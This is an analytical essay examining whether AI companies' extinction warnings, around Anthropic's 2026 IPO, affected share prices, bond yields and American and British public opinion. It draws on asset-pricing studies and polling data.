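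If Mowshowitz is right, the filing counts against the claim that warning of extinction attracts investors. It was Anthropic's most direct attempt to persuade people to buy its shares, yet it discussed extinction less forcefully than the company's own employees had without being paid to. This isn't decisive, because lawyers would have toned down almost any S-1. But legal caution didn't stop the company from being enthusiastic about AI's power. It described AI as among "the most consequential technologies in human history" and predicted cures for major diseases. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic's central business plan was to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed. People who fear losing control of AI tend to fear this process. Anthropic presented it to investors mainly as a source of growth, which suggests it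 thought AI's power would attract them without warnings of extinction.

### What analysts said in September

On September 10, two days before the slowdown call, Peck asked people in finance whether such warnings worried them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" and said investors didn't usually ask in meetings whether a company might end civilization. Mandeep Singh, who leads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the focus was on the revenue these fast-growing companies could earn. He saw the attention as an advantage for a company meeting investors before an IPO.

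Peck also gave a reason danger might raise profits. If AI is powerful enough to threaten everyone, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves, even if that spending was optional before. Cybersecurity shares jumped four days later. But that gain went to companies that sell defenses, and a frightened government could spend its money on inspectors instead.

Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company. If the government took a tenth of Anthropic without paying, every other shareholder's stake would be worth a tenth less, a loss of about $150 billion at the IPO price. This is the clearest way anyone in the article described for a warning to lose investors money, and it requires only that officials believe the warning, even if investors think it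 is nonsense.

Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, found it "telling" that Anthropic's founder had put a number on the danger, but he was far more worried about operational or security failures than about the end of humanity. He gave the example of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value because of a faulty software update rather than public alarm.

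Four people are a small sample, and Sarma and Singh were describing other people's concerns, not their own investment decisions. Still, the skeptics who commented around the IPO had similar priorities. David Trainer of the research firm New Constructs called the listing an "unprecedented test of investor gullibility" because of Anthropic's losses and its huge commitments to buy computing power. Tsoukalas worried about thin profit margins, Chinese rivals and new regulation after the midterm elections. PitchBook (2026), which scored the risks before the S-1 appeared, expected investors to keep demanding a risk premium unless Anthropic had a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029.

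PitchBook was also unsure how much control the founders would keep. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share lets them largely run the company indefinitely. The chief executive has promised to put safety first, and outside shareholders who disliked a resulting slowdown could not vote him out. Investors still paid 22 times revenue for the shares, so they can't have thought it very likely that he would act on the promise at their expense.

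### The price without the warnings

Nobody knows what Anthropic would have been worth if its leaders had never mentioned extinction. If the warnings lowered its value by 5%, then without them the IPO price would have been about $87.40 instead of $83, and the company would have raised about $6 billion more for the same number of shares. An outsider could not have detected a loss of that size from the share price, which moved by more than $4.40 on most of the days that reporters wrote about.

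A share price can also be high when many investors are afraid. Investors bought only about 6% of Anthropic's shares in the IPO, so the company needed just enough enthusiasts to buy that 6%, and frightened investors could stay away without pushing the price down. Almazora reported that most Vanguard clients who choose their own investments didn't buy shares in the offering. They may have feared superintelligence, but they may also have disliked the price or avoided new listings in general.

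It would be useful to compare Anthropic with a similar company that warned less. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since Altman's tone had softened while Anthropic's leaders kept raising extreme risks. Fortune's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) treated the two as rivals in a race to go public. In June, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its own S-1 by the time Anthropic set its price, which would have let investors compare the two companies directly, but Altman decided to wait. OpenAI therefore had no public share price while Anthropic's value rose from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, and private valuations depend on the date and terms of the funding round as well as on what investors think of the company.

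Altman gave safety as a reason to postpone OpenAI's listing, but Anthropic, which had lost the researcher and started the slowdown call, went public ten weeks later and broke the record. The alarm had not stopped investors from buying shares in a company that warns of extinction.

OpenAI now plans to list in 2027, according to Stan. Researchers will then be able to compare its share price with Anthropic's, but the comparison won't isolate the effect of warnings. Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement and endorsed the slowdown, so at most OpenAI warns less than Anthropic. The companies' products also differ in kind and quality. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because customers disliked several of its models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If investors had valued Anthropic's shares less than OpenAI's that autumn, Anthropic's models would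 have been a more likely reason than its warnings.

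## Do studies of asset prices find that AI danger is priced?

Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks, so we can't yet tell from their price how investors treat warnings of catastrophe. Economists have tried to learn more from dozens of AI announcements, thousands of news articles, and share and bond prices. They say investors "price" a danger if they pay less for the assets it threatens or, equivalently, demand a higher return for holding them.

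Most of these studies measure reactions to progress in AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen 2026) came closest to studying warnings by using newspaper coverage of AI risks, but even its results bear on catastrophe only indirectly. Another problem is theoretical: investors who fully believed a warning might have little reason to sell.

### What a chance of catastrophe does to a share

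A standard formula gives the value of a share whose dividends grow steadily forever:

value = D ÷ (r − g)

D is next year's dividend, g is its yearly growth, and r is again the return investors demand. Now suppose that each year there is also a chance h of a catastrophe that ends all payments for good. The value becomes roughly:

value = D ÷ (r + h − g)

The danger has the same effect as an increase in the return investors demand. If they demand 8% a year and dividends grow 4% a year, a safe share is worth 25 times next year's dividend. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, is about 1.05% a year. Adding that to the required return lowers the share's value to 19.8 times its dividend, or about 21% less.

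Fast-growing companies again lose more, as the table shows for three shares when investors demand 8%.

| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Dividends grow 1% a year | Dividends grow 4% a year | Dividends grow 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.4% | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| 10% | −13% | −21% | −34% |
| 25% | −29% | −41% | −59% |

These figures compare an investor who sees the danger with one who sees none. A single warning matters only as far as it changes investors' estimate of the danger. If it raised that estimate from 10% to 11%, the share in the middle column would fall by about 2%, roughly what American utilities lost after Chernobyl.

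The same warning may also raise g. If it convinces investors that AI is powerful enough to make a company's dividends grow 1.05 percentage points faster each year, the two changes cancel and the price does not change. An unchanged price could therefore mean either that investors ignored the warning or that they believed all of it.

There is good reason to expect the belief that AI is dangerous to go together with the belief that it will make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied when society should accept a risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth. His 2023 working paper on the subject argues that AI seems most likely to threaten everyone in the futures where it also greatly raises living standards.

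Jones imagines an AI that makes people's consumption grow 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer but would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the satisfaction from each doubling shrinks as people get richer, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. With a yearly risk of 2%, they should never start in either case.

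Jones made up the two risk figures for illustration, and the calculation concerns what society should choose, not what a share is worth. But it shows that a person could take the danger seriously and still want the growth, so we can't assume that investors who keep their AI shares after a warning have dismissed it.

### Why extinction need not hurt developers more than anyone else

Extinction would end the payments from every asset. Suppose an AI developer and a soft drink company each promise investors one payment in ten years. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to receive it, each promise loses 10% of its value, so the developer's promise keeps the same value relative to the soft drink company's.

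*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) makes the point more generally. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the futures where money still has value, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect it.

Event studies would miss most of the effect of a warning that made investors fear extinction, because the whole market should fall and these studies subtract market-wide movements. Some of the effect would remain, since shares in fast-growing companies should fall further than the market, but that would be true in every industry.

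Investors also can't insure themselves against extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. Someone who fears the end of the world gains from selling shares only if they spend the money first. A pension fund manager can't spend the fund's money on themselves, and will be judged on its returns only if the world survives. Such a manager could agree with Hubinger about the odds and still hold AI shares.

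A disaster that spares some people is different. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes two studies of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Finer found that American companies lost more of their value if their headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. Burdekin and Siklos concluded that investors saw only a very small chance of nuclear weapons being used. Investors evidently could tell more endangered companies from less endangered ones, at least when they expected some people to survive and own the companies that remained.

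A government ban on advanced AI would resemble the missiles in that shareholders would still be alive and could move their money to companies the ban didn't affect. Fear of a ban should therefore make developers' shares fall relative to other companies' shares, while fear of extinction should mostly make all shares fall together. Chip shares dropped on September 14, 2026, while the S&P 500 barely moved, so fear of extinction was an unlikely explanation. If developers' shares fall alone after a warning, investors are probably worried about regulation, spending or lost customers.

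This reasoning assumes that extinction is equally likely whether or not developers get rich. If AI is dangerous only when it is extremely powerful, as Jones suggests, extinction would mostly happen in futures where developers would otherwise have made enormous profits. Their shares would then lose more value than other companies' shares.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an economy with a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. The leap makes the economy 50% larger but cuts the typical household's consumption by 25%, because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Households can't buy shares in those companies, so they buy publicly traded AI shares as partial insurance against the loss.

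If the yearly chance of a leap is 1% and no leap causes extinction, AI shares in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. If one leap in five kills everyone, those multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, a drop of about 23% for AI shares and 10% for the others, though AI shares remain much more expensive. In this model, a warning that AI will take people's jobs could raise demand for AI shares, and only a warning of extinction would lower it.

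The calculation shows what could happen but doesn't estimate what investors believe. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, chose the inputs and had AI agents write nearly all of the paper. Chen acknowledges in the preface that the agents made minor mathematical errors, including in their treatment of extinction.

### What interest rates could reveal

Because share prices are so ambiguous, Chow and colleagues proposed watching interest rates. They were interested in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A person who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and neither does a person who expects to be dead. If enough people save less, borrowers must offer a higher interest rate to attract money. The simplest version of the argument is:

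real interest rate = ρ + g ÷ σ

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, g is the growth of people's consumption, and ρ measures their impatience, which rises with the chance that they won't be alive later. σ measures how willing people are to consume much more in some years than in others. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and consumption grows 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

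An interest rate of 31% would be obvious, but fear of extinction would be much harder to detect because a 10% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the rate.

There is some evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, and education is a form of saving for the future. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. The evidence is weaker for people who expect the end of the world. A comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s suggested that people saved less where they thought nuclear war was more likely, but countries differ in many other ways that could explain this.

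The interest rate formula also shows why good news about growth can lower share prices. For an average company, whose dividends grow as fast as people's consumption, we can put the formula in place of r:

value = D ÷ (ρ + g ÷ σ − g)

If σ is 1, growth has no effect on the value of the average share. If σ is 0.5 and ρ is 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 3% reduces that value by a quarter, because the higher interest rate outweighs the higher dividends. If σ is above 1, faster growth raises share prices. Economists disagree about which case is right. Chow and colleagues add that a developer might not keep the profits from transformative AI anyway, because it might have promised to give them away or a government might seize them.

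In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They argued that investors either didn't expect transformative AI in that time or were badly underestimating it. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't appeared in interest rates.

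The theory may be wrong about which way interest rates move. In the economist Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the expectation of transformative AI pushes rates up well before the technology arrives. But according to the abstract of his later model, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero and the risk premium on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Under those conditions, an AI developer would find it expensive to raise money by selling shares, even though its government could borrow almost for free.

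### Bond yields when new models appear

Andrews and Farboodi measured the yields on US government bonds before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid. On average, yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

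To check whether the result was luck, the study repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Allowing for the number of different bonds tested, random dates would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

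The result was clearer when they took account of what each release implied about progress. On the website Metaculus, members of the public forecast when the first general AI system will arrive. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that coincided with a move to an earlier date, and did not change detectably around the other 13, which coincided with a move to a later one.

These dates mark product releases, which are news about what AI can do. A release might also make people more afraid of AI, but Andrews and Farboodi did not measure fear separately. They could only ask which beliefs would explain the lower yields.

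In the simplest model they used, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both. Over 30 releases, this adds up to a drop of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in yearly risk, which they consider surprisingly large.

An "extreme outcome" in this model could be extinction, or it could be such abundance that nobody needs money. A bond payment would be worthless in either case, so the two outcomes look the same in the model. If we take the second explanation literally and assume the outcome is extinction, investors would have become less afraid of it just as forecasters began to expect powerful AI sooner. That is possible, since each new AI model came out without causing a catastrophe, but most of the people issuing warnings would not expect it.

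Andrews and Farboodi showed that this can't be the whole explanation by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. A change in the chance of extinction should affect both equally and leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio moved, at least for bonds with many years to run, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, possibly inflation.

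Other economists have offered explanations that don't involve extinction. AI may shift wealth toward shareholders, leaving buyers of safe bonds worse off and more eager to save. It may enrich people who are already wealthy and save much of what they earn. Faster growth may also make the US government more likely to repay its debts, though the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

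The paper's result has been interpreted in different ways. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reprinted the abstract of an earlier version and answered the title's question with "No", because falling yields seemed to mean that investors expected less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may well take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI wouldn't otherwise move the price of government bonds.

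If lower yields also reduce the return investors demand on shares, model releases make developers more valuable. In the earlier example, with r at 8% and g at 4%, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in r raises the share's value by 2.6%. But in Maresca's later model, investors demand a much higher return on shares.

### Open and closed models

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the exercise with more companies. Andrews and Farboodi had looked mainly at closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify, from companies including Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open models.

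Yields on long-term government bonds again fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models, but they rose by about the same amount around releases of open models. Across both kinds, the effect was roughly zero. The effect did not clearly depend on whether a model was Chinese, how well it performed, or whether forecasters had moved their predicted date for general AI. The result on forecasts conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi, who found a split between good and bad news. They report that adding Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models, left their results much the same.

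The rise in yields around open releases might reflect fear of catastrophe. Some people who warn of catastrophe consider open models especially dangerous, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back. Eliezer Yudkowsky called releasing them "sheer catastrophe". If investors agreed, they would save less and yields would rise, as Chow and colleagues predict.

But yields would also rise if investors thought open models would spread the benefits of AI more widely and make most people richer, or if companies borrowed to build their own systems around the free models. Björkegren considers several explanations and doesn't choose among them. Other news could also account for part of the difference, because there were about two dozen releases of each kind and many of them were close together.

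### Shares that move with AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied shares instead of bonds in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They obtained records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handled 380 trillion tokens of text from January 2024 to April 2026, and they estimate that it now accounts for about 2% of the world's AI use.

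They used the data to measure weekly growth in AI use, then ranked American companies by how closely their share prices followed it. In the five days around a release by a leading developer, shares in the top fifth of companies outperformed those in the bottom fifth by 1.7%. After adjusting for other known patterns in share returns, the gap was 0.9%, with weaker evidence that it wasn't due to chance.

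The sensitive companies also did better the rest of the time. On average they gained 0.6 percentage points a week more than the least sensitive companies, which would compound to about 37% in a year. About half of that weekly gap remained after excluding the weeks of major releases. The result also held when Borri and colleagues allowed for public attention to AI, measured by Google searches.

A high return can be a risk premium, or it can mean that things turned out better than investors expected. Borri and colleagues accept that their data can't settle which, because they cover little more than two years, during which AI spread very quickly. Even if the high return were a reward for bearing risk, that risk could be a slump in demand for AI rather than a disaster.

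The sensitive companies weren't necessarily AI companies either. Retailers were among the most sensitive, and health companies among the least. The study therefore shows which businesses investors expect to gain from using AI, not how they value the companies that build it.

Andrews and Farboodi also looked at share prices and found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly behaved the same around releases as at other times. The two results are compatible, because random price movements could hide a gain of 1.7%. If Nvidia's shares vary by 2 points a day, as assumed earlier, random movements over the 60 or so trading days in their longer window add up to more than 15 points. Averaging over 30 releases reduces that to about 3 points, which is still larger than the gain.

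### Ten years of newspaper articles

Shen started with 387,051 articles that The Wall Street Journal published from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that mentioned AI and used a word for risk or uncertainty. A computer program grouped words that tended to appear together into 18 topics. Shen removed four topics that had little to do with AI's dangers, then matched the other 14 to seven types of risk that MIT researchers had listed.

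Only four types received any coverage by this method: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse by malicious people, and social and environmental harm. The type called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which would naturally include a machine escaping human control, received none, so Shen couldn't test whether investors price it.

The newspaper did cover extinction. One of the articles was headlined "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction". The program presumably put such articles into broader topics, such as politics or technology companies, because they used mostly the same words.

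For each of the four remaining types, Shen measured how strongly each company's shares had reacted to unexpected amounts of news over the previous three months. Shen then compared the next month's returns for the fifth of companies that had reacted most positively and the fifth that had reacted most negatively. The returns differed reliably only for misinformation news. After adjusting for other known patterns, the most positive fifth earned 0.49% to 0.57% more per month, or about 6% to 7% a year.

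Investors must have regarded more misinformation news as good, because the shares that rose on it earned a higher return. If they had seen it as a sign that the world was becoming more dangerous, they would have accepted a lower return on those shares in exchange for protection against that danger. The higher return is therefore not a reward for bearing the danger of AI.

Shen's explanation is that the misinformation category mostly tracked politics. Coverage peaked when the European Union passed its AI Act, when the White House issued an executive order and when technology companies made voluntary safety commitments. Companies learned from these events what the rules would be. Shares that do well when the rules become clearer do badly when the rules are uncertain, so investors want extra return for holding them. The pattern also appeared in the years before ChatGPT, when few investors were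 probably thinking about extinction.

If this is right, alarm could affect developers' cost of capital through politics. A warning that led to years of argument about possible laws would make the rules less certain, and companies that invest heavily would suffer most, since theirs were the shares that tended to respond to policy news. A warning that quickly produced a clear law, even a strict one, could have the opposite effect. Shen didn't test either possibility, and the study covers American companies in general, most of which don't build AI.

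The result is also fragile. The misinformation measure comes from part of a single topic. Without the adjustments, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance. Most worryingly, by the month when Shen measured returns, the gap between the two groups' sensitivity to the news had shrunk to about a twentieth of what it was when they were chosen. If the first group was barely more sensitive to policy news by then, it is hard to be confident that policy news explains its higher return.

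### The study that seems to be missing

An event study of catastrophe warnings themselves would be the most direct test, but economists don't yet seem to have published one. A researcher could start with Shen's collection of articles, identify those about extinction by reading them instead of relying on shared vocabulary, and record the day each warning first became public. Ten years of coverage might include enough warnings to detect an average loss of 1% at suppliers such as Nvidia or at developers such as Alphabet and Meta, though many of the warnings would repeat what investors had already heard.

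The researcher would need to look at both developers' shares and the whole market. A fall in developers' shares relative to the market would suggest that investors expected the warnings to bring regulation or lost business. A fall in the whole market, with the largest losses among companies whose profits lie furthest in the future, would be closer to a sign that investors feared extinction, but this effect would be much harder to detect because almost any important economic news can move the market.

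## Does fear of AI turn people against the companies?

It is hard to tell from share prices whether investors fear extinction or lost profits, but pollsters can ask people about each directly. Several did so in September 2026, and the answers look bad for developers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

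These figures measure three different attitudes: fear of extinction, dislike of AI in general, and distrust of the companies. An illustrator can hate AI for taking away work and think talk of extinction is silly, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot can still worry about superintelligence. The attitudes would also hurt a developer in different ways. People who dislike AI may not buy it, people who distrust developers may want the government to watch them closely, and people who fear extinction may want the most advanced models stopped.

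Quinnipiac's percentages show that some Americans fear AI could threaten human survival without disliking AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Those figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% must have given both answers. By the same arithmetic, at least 20% were concerned about survival but did not expect more harm than good.

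### How many people fear extinction

The level of fear measured in a poll depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably give either answer, just as most people would be concerned about a flight with a 1% chance of crashing.

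In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate chance (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). Only 17% were "almost certain" that it could, while 22% saw a very small chance or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). A blunter statement got less agreement in a 2023 survey, in which 1,099 Americans rated "AI is likely to cause human extinction" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.86, slightly below the midpoint (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025).

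Respondents to a Quinnipiac poll were also more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Developers' catastrophe warnings are mostly about the second danger.

Political loyalties seem to affect who becomes afraid of AI. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups could have heard the same warnings, but conservatives may have listened to President Trump and David Sacks, who accused others of exaggerating the danger.

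Most people don't dismiss the warnings as advertising. In Politico's poll, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

### How many people dislike AI

Many Americans disliked AI well before September. Between February 27 and March 3, NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters to rate their feelings toward a list of public figures, places and groups, from very positive to very negative, with neutral in the middle. Fortune (2026) reported that 26% felt positive about AI and 46% felt negative. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings.

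The same poll also asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its costs, and 34% said they did while 57% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Both sides were about ten points larger than on the question that offered a neutral answer.

In June, the Pew Research Center asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, August 2026).

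In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys for Our World in Data to see how much the wording mattered. All five found more negative views than positive ones, but by very different margins. The table includes three of these surveys, NBC's poll, and a September Reuters/Ipsos poll described in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026). The Gallup figures also appear in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

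| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Negative answer | Positive answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC | February 27–March 3 | 1,000 registered voters | 46% feel negative | 26% feel positive | Fortune |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | 55% expect more harm than good | 34% expect more good | Roser |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | 3,270 adults | 39% see more harm than good | 9% see more good | Gallup |
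| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 adults | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited | McClain and Park |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | 1,277 adults | 39% see a negative impact on society | 11% see a positive one | Lange |

In Pew's survey, pessimists outnumber optimists almost six to one, but in NBC's and Quinnipiac's they outnumber them by less than two to one. The main reason is probably whether the survey offered a middle answer. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. Quinnipiac offered no such choice. Gallup's positive share is 25 points lower than Quinnipiac's, while its negative share is only 16 points lower. The middle answer seems to attract more mild optimists than mild pessimists, so a headline about the 9% who like AI exaggerates how hostile everyone else is.

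The wording of poll questions also affects what people say they want done. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough that its development should be paused. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate choice, 47% chose it and only 30% wanted to stop development until powerful systems could be evaluated for safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, though most worried that models would act on their own to harm people.

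Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to take surveys, because they can be badly biased. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked people chosen at random. YouGov pays people who join its panel, so its polls are the kind Roser left out. Such polls are probably a better guide to whether opinion is changing than to how many people hold a view.

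### Did opinion move in September?

To see a change in opinion, we need the same pollster to ask the same question twice. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a January Fox News poll in which 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the share at 71% in May, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the Associated Press and the research group NORC put it at 64% in October. These polls used different samples and possibly different wording, so they don't establish that Americans grew more worried in the spring and less worried after Coxon's resignation.

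When Reuters and Ipsos repeated a question, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since they first asked in March. But with samples of about this size, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 4 points between two polls. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good fell from 55% in March to 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times.

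These numbers could still hide a small effect. Lange reported that 69% of people had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. If the 3-point rise was real and came entirely from that group, the news turned about one in 23 of them against AI. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about one in ten, and it is unlikely to be much higher. So the most publicized warnings so far seem not to have changed most people's overall opinion of AI.

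Worry about serious risks may have grown more than general dislike. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18–21 poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The rising concern in its title can be consistent with Quinnipiac's steady figures, because people can become more worried about a distant danger without expecting AI to make daily life worse.

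Opinion had already worsened before September. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, almost back to the 40% it recorded in 2023. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the same year. That question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital chain, so it measures distrust of developers only indirectly.

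The change came earlier in Pew's surveys, where the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The extinction statement and the open letter calling for a pause both came out in 2023, but many people also first used or read about ChatGPT that year, so either the warnings or ChatGPT could explain the rise.

These polls don't rule out an effect from earlier warnings. Gallup's May survey came after Amodei's January essay and Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, so either could have contributed to the fall since 2025. But if extinction warnings were the main influence on opinion, the polls should have shown a clear jump in September, and they didn't.

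### Jobs, electricity and daily life

Worry about jobs is the most obvious alternative explanation. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. Both figures are higher than the share of people who say they dislike AI in most polls.

Pew also reported the answers to both questions by age, which allows a rough test. If fear for jobs is making people dislike AI, concern about AI should have grown most in the age groups that became most pessimistic about jobs.

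| Age | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +16 points | +12 points |
| 30–49 | +4 points | +8 points |
| 65 and over | 0 | +5 points |
| 50–64 | −9 points | +3 points |

The four groups rank in the same order in both columns. Four groups are too few to prove much, since unrelated changes would line up this way one time in 24. But extinction warnings don't easily explain the pattern, because people of all ages could hear them. Gallup found a similar pattern among people aged 18 to 29. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%.

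Fear of job losses explains the recent change in how people feel about AI better than it explains how they felt before. Americans aged 65 and over are the age group most concerned about AI, at 59%, but the least likely to expect job losses, though 63% do. Few of them have a career to lose, so their concern must have other causes.

One reason may be the cost of electricity, since data centers use a great deal of it. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in early 2026, 53% of people named an electricity problem as their biggest concern about AI (29% higher costs and 24% blackouts), while 21% named job losses. People direct that anger at data centers, which voters can block locally.

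People also worry about AI's effect on relationships. In June 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They found that 60% were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

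In the same survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel the economic and political system works against them see AI as part of that system. Amodei similarly attributes the public's hostility mainly to decades of distrust in companies and governments.

The 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used gives that view some support. People who trusted AI companies also tended to trust governments, with a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who saw more risk from AI tended to trust the companies less, but that correlation was weaker, at −0.39. Based on the squares of these correlations, trust in governments could account for 46% of the variation in trust in companies, and perceived risk for 15%. The 46% is probably too high,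 because the survey asked about trust in governments and companies as parts of the same question, and some people choose similar numbers all the way down a list.

Pollsters can't measure exactly how much dislike of AI comes from worry about jobs, electricity or extinction, since many people worry about all three. In the September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 73% of people worried that AI companies haven't done enough to prevent "serious harm to society". Some were thinking of extinction, others of hackers or unemployment. A developer that stopped talking about extinction would still face most of the other complaints.

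### Britain and the rest of Europe

The British also became more worried about AI around the time of the September warnings, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In October, Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2026) reported that three in five were not fans of the large AI companies. But Britons' concerns center on privacy and trust, and half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

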